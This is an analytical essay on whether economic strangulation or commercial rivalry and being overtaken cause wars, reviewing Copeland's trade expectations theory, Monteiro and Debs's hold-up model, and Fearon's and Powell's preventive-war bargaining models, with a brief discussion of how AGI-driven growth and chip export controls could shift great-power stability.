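# Economic strangulation and commercial rivalry as causes of war, and where AI-driven growth would fall between them

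## Two kinds of economic threat, and what makes one a matter of survival

States compete over trade, resources and industry all the time but seldom go to war over them. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, a few months after Washington stopped selling it oil, yet Britain let the United States overtake it as the leading industrial economy without a war. A common explanation is that the two situations posed different threats. A country that loses something it cannot run without may cease to function as a state, while a country that loses customers or rank becomes poorer or less prestigious and usually adjusts. The distinction matters again now because artificial intelligence may let one country's economy pull away from its rivals' faster than any has before.

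American officials drew the same line in public after the oil crisis of 1973, when Arab producers had cut off the United States and prices had stayed high. *Business Week* asked Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, whether he had considered military action on oil prices. In the transcript that the Department of State (1975) printed in its *Bulletin*, Kissinger called this "a very dangerous course", but he distinguished a dispute over price from "some actual strangulation of the industrialized world", for which he would not rule out force. President Gerald Ford told *Time* that strangulation was "the key word", according to The Press' *Ford backs Kissinger* (1975). A week later, in *The President's News Conference*, Ford (1975) said that a strangled country "has the right to protect itself against death", but that a new embargo comparable to the one in 1973 would not count as strangulation.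 Both men were answering hypothetical questions, and oil producers were listening, so their words are weak evidence of what the United States would have done. They do show that two leaders were willing to set the threshold above an embargo that had already hurt the country.

### The terms, and the scale they sit on

Economic strangulation is a deliberate cut-off of goods, money or routes that a state cannot replace in time to keep its economy or armed forces working. The usual example is the 1941 oil embargo against Japan. Commercial rivalry is competition for markets, investment and industrial leadership in which neither side denies the other what it needs to function, as when Japanese carmakers won over American buyers in the 1980s. Economic displacement is the loss of relative economic size, markets or industrial leadership to a faster-growing rival, without any cut-off. Britain went through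 it as the American economy outgrew its own. Displacement can result from rivalry, but it can also happen without much of it, simply because the other country has more people and land.

A survival-level threat is one that leaders believe would end their state's ability to defend or govern itself, and so might justify a very risky war. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think a technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. Likewise, the effect of an economic loss on stability depends on what leaders think it will do to their state.

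Economic threats range by degrees from rivalry to strangulation. Tariffs make a country's exports more expensive, but it can still sell them. Losing export markets does more harm, because a state that cannot sell abroad soon lacks the money to buy abroad. A country denied new technology keeps what it already has but misses the next generation, so the harm starts small and accumulates. A total cut-off of fuel, food or finance can stop factories and ships within months.

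Where an act falls on this scale depends partly on the target country. Ford pointed out that the United States imported a little more than a third of its oil at the time of the 1973 embargo, and warned that if trends continued it would import over half by 1985, when the same embargo would do far more damage. A mild measure can also alarm a government because of what it may foreshadow. The political scientist Dale Copeland makes this point about the American Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), a discussion of Copeland's book *Economic Interdependence and War*. Copeland reasons that a state facing high tariffs will tend to expect worse access in the future. Copeland uses the term "trade expectations" for such beliefs about future access to imports and markets, as distinct from present trade.

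### Why a war over economics needs explaining

Even a total cut-off does not explain a war by itself. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war leaves both sides poorer, and both governments know this beforehand, there should be some settlement that each would prefer to fighting. An explanation therefore has to show not only that a state stood to gain from war, but also why it could not get most of that gain by bargaining.

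This example uses invented numbers and builds on the model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two states dispute resources worth 100. War would destroy 20, and state A has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80. Fighting is then worth 48 to A (60% of 80) and 32 to B, so any peaceful split that gives A between 48 and 68 leaves both sides at least as well off as war. This range is 20 wide because war would destroy 20. If A's chance of winning rises to 90%, the range moves to between 72 and 92. B must then concede much more, but still does better by conceding than by fighting.

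The same reasoning applies to oil. A supplier and a desperate customer should be able to agree on a quantity, a price and a political concession that leave both better off than a war would. An explanation of a war over oil therefore has to show why they failed to reach such a deal, as well as why the customer needed the oil.

Bargains still fail, partly because governments hide their strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan could not correct Russia's error without revealing the plans its chances depended on, so Russia kept refusing its offers. Such bluffing and secrecy can spoil any negotiation. With economic threats, the obstacle is more often what Fearon and Powell call a commitment problem, in which a peaceful deal exists but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power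 has grown, or while it has the advantage.

### Two promises that are hard to make

The first case is a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. While it is still weak, a rising state has good reason to offer a declining one generous terms to avoid war. But it cannot bind itself to those terms ten years from now, when it could demand better ones. The declining state may therefore choose preventive war, a war begun now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Fearon argues that this inability to guarantee future terms, rather than faster growth alone, causes such wars.

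Powell adds that the shift has to be large and rapid, because a rising state can concede at most everything now in dispute. A state in slow decline loses less each year than it would by fighting, so the two sides can keep adjusting. But if the decline is very fast, even the largest possible offer today may be less than what the declining state is about to lose.

Scholars disagree about how often this happens. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) say that economic shifts of the necessary size and speed are exceedingly rare. They cite an older observation that the weaker side, not the dominant one, started almost all the major wars of the early twentieth century.

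Monteiro and Debs base their own account on a different promise, one that the dominant state cannot make. Suppose a country must buy raw materials abroad, on terms that a stronger power can worsen through tariffs or sanctions. The stronger power cannot credibly promise not to do this, especially if it fears that the weaker country's growth will one day pay for a bigger army. The weaker country expects to lose part of whatever it builds, so it builds less. They call this an economic hold-up problem. Peace then wastes the growth that never happens, which contradicts the puzzle's premise that only war is wasteful. If the lost growth exceeds the losses from a war, no division of what is left will satisfy both sides.

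The two mechanisms predict different attackers. On the power-shift account, a rising state should wait because its position improves with time, but on the hold-up account it may attack while still weak, because peace under another state's domination holds back its growth. Monteiro and Debs's cases are Japan and Germany in 1941, a narrow base of two countries in one world war, and they grant that economic motives were only some of those at work.

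### What to ask of each case

Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer in the Copeland roundtable, objects that Copeland examines crises, wars and the years leading up to them, but omits periods when great powers got along, as Britain and the United States did after 1896. Without peaceful periods for comparison, any economic grievance that happens to precede a war will look like its cause. The same four questions can be asked about both wars and peaceful periods.

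The severity of a trade cutoff depends on how soon the loss is felt and whether there are substitutes. Copeland imagines a country with an output of 100 before it opens to trade. Trade raises this to 110, and the economy reorganises itself around imports. If the partner then cuts it off, output drops to 85, because factories that relied on foreign materials stand idle. The country's real dependence is the whole fall of 25, not the 10 it gained. Patrick Shea, another reviewer, objected that the country can undo its specialisation and climb back to 100. Copeland answered that this may take five years, during which its neighbours have reached 115, 120 or 130. The reply is fair, but it means that the harm remaining after the first shock is relative decline. At this point, even the best-known theory of strangulation relies on a fear of displacement.

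An economic loss is more likely to be a matter of survival if it weakens the state's ability to defend itself. A lack of aviation fuel grounds an air force, while competition from cheaper foreign cars does not. In the long run, though, losing markets to a rival can also weaken a state's defence, since a much richer rival can buy a much larger military. James Fearon, in a chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, argues that before nuclear weapons a state's power to resist invasion depended crucially on the size of its economy, but that this is no longer true for a state with a secure nuclear force.

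The two kinds of threat differ in whether force could repair the loss. Soldiers can seize an oilfield or reopen a strait, but they cannot capture a rival's growth rate. The most a war can do about displacement is damage the rival's economy, while doing great harm to one's own. This may be the simplest reason governments put up with being outproduced. Even where there is something to seize, the attempt may go badly. Kissinger, with Vietnam in mind, remarked that "it is easier to get into a war than to get out of it".

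Whether an economic threat is a matter of survival depends partly on whether the state has an acceptable peaceful way out. Oil consumers had one in 1975, though it was tedious. Kissinger's programme was to save about three million barrels a day, set up a $25 billion fund for countries in financial trouble and bring in new sources of energy. The producers were also constrained, since Algeria, Iran and Venezuela needed the revenue. A state under embargo can often get its supplies back by giving the other side what it wants, but whether that is acceptable depends on the demand. A government may find the demand harder to accept than the shortage, particularly if its leaders rose to power by promising never to yield on the point.

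How quickly an economic threat takes effect and how much it weakens a country's defence determine whether it puts the country's survival at risk. Whether leaders go to war over it also depends on what force could achieve and what the other side would settle for. Even when survival is at stake, leaders may not fight if surrender looks better than defeat.

### Three views, and what AI changes

There are roughly three views on which economic threats lead to war. The first is that states fight when they lose access to what they need or expect to, or when a dominant power can cut them off at will. The second is that a state being overtaken may prefer to fight before the gap widens, even if no one has denied it anything. The third, in Fearon's later chapter, is that neither loss is worth a war between nuclear powers, because a state that can destroy an invader's cities is safe from conquest however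 poor it becomes.

AI is relevant to all three. Many researchers and companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Some of them expect it to lead to explosive growth, which is many times faster than any modern rate and often put at 30% a year or more. At 30%, an economy doubles in under three years. If one country grew like that and its rival did not, ordinary commerce would have produced the large and rapid shift that Monteiro and Debs consider so rare. Fearon doubts that the shift would come so abruptly, at least in military terms. Putting new ideas into practice still requires factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree, and that takes time whether the ideas come from people or AI.

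AI also depends on inputs that a rival can withhold, above all the advanced chips used to train and run it. Very few firms can make these chips, and the United States already restricts their sale to China. A country could therefore fall behind because another state denies it chips. Its decline would be a case of displacement caused by a partial cut-off, and its leaders would have both reasons for alarm, because the gap would widen every year and the state restricting the chips could not credibly promise to lift the restrictions.

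## The view that cutting off supplies causes war

Liberals have long held that trade keeps the peace because a war would destroy the trade. Realists, who think states care most about their own security, answer that trade makes a country vulnerable and tempts it to seize what it now has to buy. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that either side can be right, because trade keeps the peace as long as leaders expect it to continue but pushes them towards war when they expect to lose it.

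### From dependence to war

The argument starts with dependence, the difference between a country's output while it trades and its output after a cut-off. Copeland's imagined country produces 110 while it trades and would produce 85 after a cut-off, so its dependence is 25. In McAllister and colleagues, Copeland adds figures for its trading partner, which also starts at 100, produces 107 with the trade and would produce 95 after a cut-off, so its dependence is 12. The more dependent country is 3 ahead of its partner while trade lasts and would be 10 behind after a cut-off. The partner would lose about half as much if the trade stopped, so it can threaten to stop it.

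Whether a dependent country has reason to fight depends heavily on how likely its leaders think a cut-off is. In the same example, suppose they expect a war to leave them with 95, after allowing for its damage and the chance of defeat. If they are 90% sure that trade will stay open, peace is worth 107.5 on average and war makes no sense. If they are only 20% sure, peace is worth 90 and war looks better. The country trades the same amount in both cases, so measuring only its current trade would miss the difference.

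Copeland places Germany from 1900 to 1914 in the pessimistic position because it traded heavily but its leaders had reason to think other countries were preparing to cut it off. The Soviet Union between 1972 and 1974 was in the opposite position. It traded little with the United States but hoped to trade much more, which gave it an incentive to cooperate.

Whether an expected loss leads to war depends on what leaders want. Copeland assumes that they care only about their country's security, calculate rationally, and value the distant future as much as the present. Such leaders would put up with being poorer, but they would find it much harder to accept falling behind, because a country whose economy shrinks relative to its neighbours' will in time be weaker than they are. Copeland therefore sees a war over supplies as a preventive war, which the attacker fights to prevent its own decline.

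Patrick Shea objected that real leaders discount the future, and that Copeland never specifies how far ahead they look. A government that looks five years ahead may choose differently from one that looks fifty years ahead. Copeland replied that every theory has to start from some unrealistic assumptions, which a historian can relax when a case calls for it. Relaxing assumptions this way is normal practice, but it also makes it easier to explain away cases that do not fit the theory.

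### How suspicion feeds on itself

*On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) lists six reasons Copeland gives why a partner might stop trading. The partner may fear the dependent country's growth, it may be running out of raw materials and need to look elsewhere, or its legislature may reject what its executive has agreed to. The other three involve third parties: the dependent country's relations with other great powers, instability in a small state that both partners need, and moves by another great power that force the partner to intervene somewhere. A dependent country can do little about most of these, even if it behaves well.

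The result can be what Copeland calls a trade-security spiral. A country that doubts its future access tries to secure it, for instance by sending warships to protect its trade routes or taking control of a region that supplies it. Its partner cannot be sure whether this is a precaution or the start of a conquest, so it restricts trade to keep a possible enemy from growing stronger. The restriction confirms the first country's doubts, and that country tries harder to secure its access. Since leaders on both sides can see this coming, Copeland expects them to be moderate for as long as they can, and to try diplomacy when trade has already fallen. In the realist John Mearsheimer's theory, by contrast, states always assume the worst about each other and so have no trust to lose.

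Copeland's main example of a spiral set off by domestic politics is the collapse of détente, the period in the early 1970s when Cold War tensions eased. According to the Independent Institute's review of Copeland's later work, the 1972 trade deal led Moscow to pull back temporarily in Vietnam and to let Washington manage the settlement of the 1973 war between Egypt and Israel. American domestic politics then prevented the promised trade, and the Soviet Union renewed its support in Vietnam, moved into several African countries and later invaded Afghanistan. The order of events fits the theory, but the case is suggestive at most, because the invasion came years after the trade deal failed and Moscow had other reasons for it.

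Richard Maass, another reviewer in the roundtable, asked why the less dependent country would trade at all if doing so made a rival stronger. If it must one day cut the rival off to recover its losses, he reasoned, it would be safer never to start. Copeland answered that trade gives the rival a reason to behave well in the meantime, as US trade with China did from 1985 to 2010, and that the rival may never overtake the less dependent country.

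### Why a dominant state cannot promise fair terms

Leaders who expect ruin from a cut-off still need a reason to prefer war to a bad deal, especially if they are the weaker side and will probably lose. Monteiro and Debs think accounts like Copeland's don't give one, and they built their hold-up model to provide it.

The model has two players, a hegemon that dominates the international economy and a challenger that depends on it. In each period, the challenger decides how much to invest, and the investment produces an output. The hegemon then either declares war or offers the challenger a share of that output, keeping the rest through tariffs or sanctions. The challenger accepts or fights. If it accepts, the hegemon can still take more, up to a limit, because nothing binds it to the deal. In a war, the winner keeps the current output and everything produced later, the loser gets nothing,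 and the war reduces both sides' payoffs in every period that follows.

A hegemon that wants peace has to leave the challenger about as much as the challenger could expect to win by fighting, and has no reason to leave it more. A challenger with a 30% chance of victory can therefore count on keeping about 30% of what it produces, although it pays for all of the investment. As a result, it invests too little, and both sides lose the output that more investment would have produced.

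Peace survives only if this lost output is no larger than the cost of war. For the two-period version of the game, the condition is

δ × W ≤ (1 + δ) × (c₁ + c₂)

where W is the net output lost in the second period, δ is the discount factor (how much a unit of output next period is worth today), and c₁ and c₂ are what the war costs each side per period. W appears only once because the challenger has already made its first-period investment when the two sides decide whether to fight. The costs of war fall in both periods.

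Suppose an investment of I produces an output of 2√I and each unit of investment costs 1. A country that kept all its output would invest 1, produce 2 and have a net gain of 1. A challenger with a chance p of winning a war keeps only a fraction p of each extra unit of output, so it invests only p². Its economy then has a net gain of 2p − p², which is (1 − p)² less than if it kept all its output.

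| Challenger's chance of winning | Investment | Output | Net gain | Lost in peace | War follows if the two sides' combined cost per period is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.49 | about 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | about 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.04 | about 0.02 |

If the challenger's chance of winning is 0.3, peace wastes 0.49. Discounting brings this to 0.44, and dividing by 1.9 gives a threshold of about 0.23, nearly a quarter of what the challenger's economy could earn each period if nobody held it back. If the chance is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.02, and the losses from almost any war would exceed it. The threshold also depends on patience, which Shea had asked Copeland to account for. If δ is 0.5, the threshold for the weak challenger falls from 0.23 to 0.16.

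The threshold for war depends on the challenger's chance of winning in the second period, after any rise in its power. A challenger whose chance rises from 0.1 in the first period to 0.3 in the second is gaining power quickly, but it will still be too weak to protect most of what it produces, so the threshold stays at 0.23. If its chance were going to reach 0.8, it would soon get good terms without fighting, and war would hardly ever be worthwhile. A weak state may therefore fight while it is rising if it expects to remain weak. Monteiro and Debs add that waiting cannot make war worthwhile if it isn't already, because every gain in strength also improves the terms the challenger can get peacefully.

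The model's condition shows when no deal can satisfy both sides, but not which side attacks, and a challenger with a 10% chance of victory seems an unlikely attacker. The gain from war also depends on the assumption that the winner can run the economy at full capacity. Erik Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, doubts that conquerors can do this in a modern economy, because nobody can force skilled workers to be creative. If he is right, the model fits wars for oilfields and farmland better than wars for advanced industry.

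Fear of the challenger's growth also matters less than it may seem. Apart from a fixed amount, the hegemon's income in the second period is its share of the challenger's output, which is 0.42 when the challenger's chance of winning a war is 0.3, 0.50 when it is 0.5 and 0.32 when it is 0.8. With these numbers, a hegemon would gain from a very weak challenger growing stronger until the odds were even. Monteiro and Debs have to assume the challenger is past that point when they model a hegemon that deliberately holds it back.

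They do this in a version with no final period, in which what the challenger keeps today adds to its military strength tomorrow. An efficient peace can then last only if the hegemon gains little by taking more from the challenger. For example, if taking the extra payment would cut the challenger's chance of winning a war by 0.1, and the economy's full net gain is 1 per period, such a peace requires the combined cost of war to be at least 0.1. Anything that limits how much the hegemon can take therefore makes peace easier to keep. Monteiro and Debs name two such limits. International trade rules can make it costly to single out one country, and a challenger with a large sphere of influence of its own has less to fear from restrictions.

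Both limits were weak in the 1930s. Monteiro and Debs calculate that Germany's economy grew from 31% of the size of America's in 1929 to 43% in 1938, and Japan's from 15% to 23% by 1940, so both countries attacked a much larger economy while they were catching up with it. For Japan, the embargo plainly links its attack to supplies. Germany depended on American money. Between 1921 and 1931 it received 27 billion marks in private American loans, more than the 19.1 billion it had to pay in reparations for the First World War. The lending dried up at the end of the 1920s, industrial production collapsed, and a third of the labour force was out of work by early 1933, when Hitler became chancellor. He had already written in 1928 that Germany needed land in the east to hold its own against the United States. In April 1939, he told the Reichstag that a people under boycott would be "all the more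 willing to fight".

The German case is much weaker evidence than the Japanese one. In the same month, Roosevelt had offered Hitler talks on freer trade if Germany renounced attacks on its neighbours. Monteiro and Debs say, correctly, that no American president could have bound successors to such an offer. But they acknowledge that Hitler wanted the conquests, and there is little sign that a binding offer would have changed this. By the time Germany declared war on the United States, it controlled much of Europe, and American ships had orders to fire on its warships in the western Atlantic. German leaders therefore had ample reason to expect war, whatever they thought about credit and raw materials.

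### The dispute over the evidence

Copeland's 2015 book draws on broader evidence, 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers went through a crisis or war, or ended a long rivalry. For each period, Copeland asked whether economic interdependence played any part in the outcome and, if so, which theory explained the leaders' decisions. The headline figure of 86.7% support for trade expectations theory covers only the 30 periods in which Copeland judged that interdependence mattered. Out of all 40, the share is 65%, or 26 periods, including some that the theory only partly explains. The share is 28% for Mearsheimer's kind of realism and 7% for the liberal theory. One period can count for more than one theory.

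Benjamin Fordham thinks these figures rest on loose coding. Copeland doesn't explicitly define a great power. He counts China as one in the Opium War of 1839 and in its conflicts with Japan, but not in the Korean War, which he treats as a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. He divides the Cold War into 11 periods but counts the Napoleonic Wars as one. He settles some cases in a few sentences, and attributes the European wars of 1792 to 1801 to ideology based on two citations.

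Copeland's reply answers most of these criticisms. The cases treated briefly are mainly the ten periods that had nothing to do with trade, which Copeland attributed to domestic causes, following the consensus of historians. Copeland divided the periods according to shifts in behaviour, the region in dispute and whether a case was independent of the others. This rule worked against the theory, since splitting up the Napoleonic Wars would have given it several successes instead of one. Dropping the two Sino-Japanese wars would also help the theory, because Copeland had attributed them to rival theories. By the same calculation, the theory's share of the cases would rise from 65% to 68%.

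Copeland's reply is less convincing on the peaceful pairs that Fordham found missing, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. Copeland added some marginal crises to avoid the charge of selection bias and included the endings of rivalries, but neither step adds pairs that never became rivals. The reply also does not discuss the Anglo-American example. Morelli and Sonno argue that the omission biases the result against the liberal theory in particular. If trade prevents wars, a list of wars leaves out the cases where it succeeded.

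Gartzke adds that trade may keep countries from becoming rivals in the first place, an effect that studies of rivals alone would miss. Governments that expect to fight also tend to cut their trade first, so low trade before a war may result from hostility that already existed. The United States, for example, worked hard to keep Western merchants from trading with the Soviet Union. The documents Copeland uses can show whether the hostility or the drop in trade came first, but only for the cases in his sample.

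Statistics on all countries avoid the problem of choosing cases, but they are weaker evidence about motives. Morelli and Sonno reran two earlier studies of militarised disputes, measuring bilateral dependence as the trade between two countries divided by the total imports of both. Pairs with higher bilateral dependence had fewer disputes, as liberals would expect. Disputes were more common where only one neighbour had oil and the oil lay close to the border.

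They then split a smaller sample, covering roughly the 1990s, by how unevenly the two countries relied on foreign inputs for their exports. The peaceful effect of trade held up in pairs with similar reliance but was no longer significant in uneven pairs, where uneven ownership of oil was associated with more disputes. Copeland's theory would predict this, since fear should grow where one side is much more exposed than the other. But Morelli and Sonno call the test preliminary. It also counts any use of force between neighbours, most of them minor powers, so it is weak evidence on whether a great power would start a major war.

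Copeland's theory also leaves largely unexplained where leaders' expectations come from, and better data cannot close that gap. In a review essay, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), the political scientist Jack Snyder praised Copeland's historical research but thought it left important questions open about how to develop and test the theory. Monteiro and Debs cite Snyder for the complaint that Copeland does not trace expectations back to objective features of the international system. Scholars who know that a war broke out can usually find worried leaders in the archives, but to predict war they would need to know beforehand which conditions make leaders worry. Gartzke makes a similar point about beliefs. If both governments foresee the same future, the one that will fall behind has reason to object even when trade is open. If they foresee different futures, whether they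 fight depends on where their beliefs come from, and Copeland says little about that.

The hold-up model partly fills this gap, because an outsider can observe the size of a country's sphere of influence and the strength of trade rules in advance. Monteiro and Debs also use it to explain the pair missing from Copeland's sample. They argue that the United States already dominated its own hemisphere in the late nineteenth century, so Britain could do little to choke its growth and Americans had little reason to fight over access. But they make this argument in a few sentences of their conclusion, without the archival work that Copeland did on the wars.

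Maass points out that most of Copeland's cases are about great powers competing to control a third region, such as Manchuria, Turkey or the Middle East, and few are about one power refusing to sell to another. A government that fights for Manchuria because it might one day need the coal is acting on a fear much broader than strangulation. If the theory includes such fears, it can explain more wars, but it gives less support to the narrower claim that cutting off supplies causes war.

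### The 2024 book and China

Copeland extended the theory to American history in *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), where he calls it dynamic realism. He divides the world economy into three realms, in which a great power trades with its own allies, with neutral countries and with its rival's partners. He argues that every great power wants to expand beyond the first realm, and that whether its leaders turn hostile depends mostly on how confident they are of access to the other two. In his account, President William McKinley went to war with Spain in 1898 largely because the European powers were carving up Africa and China and might shut American trade out of much of the world. Most accounts of that war put more weight on public opinion, business interests or blundering.

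By the same reasoning, denying a country technology can cause conflict. In an Air University Press review of *A World Safe for Commerce*, the American air force officer Daniel McGuire reports Copeland's view that the hostility of the early 1960s came chiefly from Washington's refusal to sell the Soviet Union more advanced goods. The two sides traded very little at the time, so Moscow had hardly any supplies to lose, but it lacked the prospect of catching up.

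The final chapter describes four possible futures for China. In two, its economy overtakes America's, and in the other two it levels off. In each pair, China's leaders are either rational and concerned with security, or driven by something else, such as glory or the spread of Chinese socialism. The best outcome for the United States is a China whose economy levels off under security-minded leaders, and the worst is one whose economy overtakes America's under leaders with other motives. Copeland does not predict which future will happen, but he rejects Hal Brands and Michael Beckley's argument that China's power has already peaked.

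In an Independent Institute review, Nathaniel Smith sets out Copeland's policy advice. Washington should avoid worsening the prospects of a rival in economic decline, since Japan in 1941 showed how such a country may react. It should not assume that China's Belt and Road Initiative, which builds infrastructure abroad, is aggressive, because all great powers seek trade beyond their allies. It should also consider that Chinese actions that look like a quest for glory may be attempts to hold the regime together at home. Smith thought the tariffs President Joe Biden imposed in May 2024 did the opposite of what Copeland recommends.

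McGuire found this chapter the least satisfying. Copeland relies heavily on American leverage, and the chapter doesn't hold the Chinese government partly responsible for how things turn out until near the end. The historian Jeremy Black, in a review also titled *A World Safe for Commerce*, objects that Copeland takes talk of the national interest too much at face value and pays too little attention to the regional politics behind it. That objection partly applies to the China chapter too, since tariffs often have as much to do with voters in particular industries as with any plan to contain a rival.

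In 2018, Monteiro and Debs were more optimistic about China. They granted that its dependence on foreign markets could be a problem, but thought that nuclear weapons made war very destructive and that China's membership of the World Trade Organization discouraged Washington from restricting its trade. They expected trade to keep promoting peace as long as those conditions lasted. The tariffs and American limits on chip sales suggest that membership offers less protection than they supposed.

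The two theories also have different implications for US policy. Copeland thinks that a dominant state can reassure a rival by building a reputation as a reliable trading partner. On the hold-up account, that reputation offers little reassurance if the next president can discard it, and a rival is safer with markets and suppliers beyond Washington's reach. By that reasoning, the Belt and Road Initiative would lower the risk of war once it was in place. The danger would come while China was still building it, because the United States might try to stop it, as it tried to stop Japan from building a sphere of its own.

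## The view that being overtaken causes war

A country can keep all its suppliers and still become weaker relative to a rival whose economy is growing faster. Several scholars think this alone can cause a major war. As its economy grows, the rival can pay for more ships and soldiers and press for changes that nobody would have conceded before. A government that sees this coming may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

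### From Organski to Allison

In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out power transition theory, which holds that an even balance of power makes war more likely. Many earlier writers thought an even balance kept the peace, since neither side could be confident of winning. In Organski's account, the strongest country arranges the international order to suit itself, and weaker ones put up with it because they have no hope of changing it. Industrialisation then allows one of them to catch up. If its leaders resent the existing order, the danger of war peaks as the two countries draw level, when the rising country has a real chance of victory and the dominant one still has a lot to defend.

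In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin traced the problem to the cost of leadership. A dominant state must pay for garrisons, fleets and help to allies, and these costs tend to rise as its lead shrinks. In time the countries that make the rules are no longer the strongest, and what Gilpin called a hegemonic war decides who will make them next. The declining state can delay this by raising more revenue or giving up commitments. It can also attack the challenger while still ahead, which Gilpin thought the most attractive response because it removes the cause.

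*The Origins of Major War* (2000), an earlier book by Copeland, argues that states that are militarily dominant but declining start major wars, especially when their leaders expect a deep decline that they can't stop. Copeland distinguishes military power, economic power and potential power, meaning the population, land and resources that a country has yet to develop. A state with a strong army but a weaker economy and less potential than its rivals has the most to fear, because its military lead won't last. Copeland's main example is Germany, which had the best army in Europe in 1914 but far less land and fewer people than neighbouring Russia.

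Graham Allison popularized the idea as "Thucydides's trap", after the Greek historian's remark that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases in five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Tadeusz Kugler, reviewing Steve Chan's book-length critique of Allison in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), complains that the trap is a "rebranding of near seventy years of research". It does differ from Organski's theory, which needs a challenger that resents the existing order, while Allison mainly emphasizes the stress of the transition itself.

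### Who attacks

These writers disagree about who starts the war. Organski expected the challenger to start it, while Copeland expects the declining state to. Organski also observed that the weaker side had started almost all the major wars of the twentieth century, which Monteiro and Debs cite against the preventive-war account. In the bargaining models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state has every reason to wait, so if rising states do start the wars, something other than the power shift must be causing those wars.

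This view is difficult to apply because a country can gain on one rival while losing ground to another. In 1914 Germany was weaker than the coalition it fought. It was gaining on Britain, but its leaders expected it to lose ground to Russia. Allison counts the First World War as a rising Germany challenging Britain, while Copeland counts it as a declining Germany attacking Russia. Both descriptions fit the economic facts, so the disagreement is about which rival German leaders had in mind.

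German leaders seem to have been thinking mostly about Russia. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that they wanted war to block Russia's rise and insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame. Fearon, by contrast, thinks they accepted a serious risk of war but hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. On his reading, fear of decline made them far readier to gamble but was not enough to cause the war by itself.

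The Belfer Center's summaries include attacks by both leading and rising powers. When Charles of Spain became Holy Roman emperor in 1519, Francis I of France, then the leading land power in western Europe, saw Habsburg territory on most sides and pushed allies to invade Navarre and Luxembourg. In 1630 the rising state moved first. Sweden's army had grown from 15,000 to 45,000 men in forty years when King Gustavus Adolphus landed in northern Germany. The Habsburgs were planning a Baltic fleet, and Gustavus justified the landing by telling the Swedish nobles that the Catholic powers would reach Sweden's borders unless someone resisted them in time. A rising state that expects its rival to hem it in can have as much reason to attack early as a declining one.

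In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can dictate terms. The usual explanation is that it expects the rival to attack later, but the model does not require this. Fearon's illustration is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to raise prices and extract concessions. By one account, that leverage was President George Bush's main worry at the first National Security Council meeting after the invasion. But Iraq had gained Kuwait's oil by conquest, so a war could reverse that gain in a way that it could not reverse a rival's growth.

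### How large a fall makes war worthwhile

Fearon's model gives an exact condition for preventive war. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the stake is worth a total of 10 over all periods, starting now. The declining state would win a war fought today with probability p₁, but a war fought in any later period with only probability p₂. The winner takes the whole stake in every period from then on, and fighting costs the declining state c.

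If it fights now, it can expect p₁/(1 − δ) − c. If it waits, the most generous thing the rising state can do is hand over the entire stake for this period, which is worth 1. From then on the rising state will offer only enough to make a war not worth fighting, which comes to p₂ − c(1 − δ) in each period. The declining state therefore attacks if

p₁ − δp₂ > (1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.70 to 0.66, the whole future is worth 10, and war would reduce its payoff by 1. Fighting now is worth 7 − 1 = 6. Waiting is worth at most 1 now plus 0.56 in each later period, or about 6.04 after discounting, so peace is just possible. If its chance is about to fall to 0.40 instead, waiting is worth at most 3.7, so it attacks.

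| Chance of winning now | Chance from next period | War pays if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | never |

The formula alone gives 24 instead of 6, but at a cost that high it would have the rising state demanding more than the whole stake, which is impossible. Waiting is always worth at least the 1 on offer today, so war is better than waiting only if 7 − c is more than 1, which means the cost c must be below 6.

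The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.70 to 0.40 takes ten periods, at three points a period, the declining state never gains by going to war, even if war costs it nothing, because each period's loss is small enough for the rising state to make up. If war would cost 1, for instance, the rising state can avoid it by leaving the declining state 87% of the stake in the first period, 84% in the second, and so on. The declining state still ends up with much less than it had.

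The last two rows of the table bear on Organski's idea that parity is the dangerous moment. A drop of four points is never worth a war to a state with an even chance of winning, but it can be worth quite a costly war to a state with a 90% chance. The rising state can delay war by temporarily giving up its own share as compensation. A near-equal has half the stake to offer, while a weak newcomer has only about a tenth.

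Powell reaches a similar condition by a slightly different route. In Fearon's model the rising state makes all the offers, so it pockets whatever peace saves. Powell lets the declining state make them, which gives it more reason to keep the peace. If leaders care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning between one round of bargaining and the next, and d is the share of the stake that fighting destroys for good. A shift of 30 points brings war only if fighting would destroy less than about 23% of what is at stake, and a shift of 4 points only if it would destroy less than 4%.

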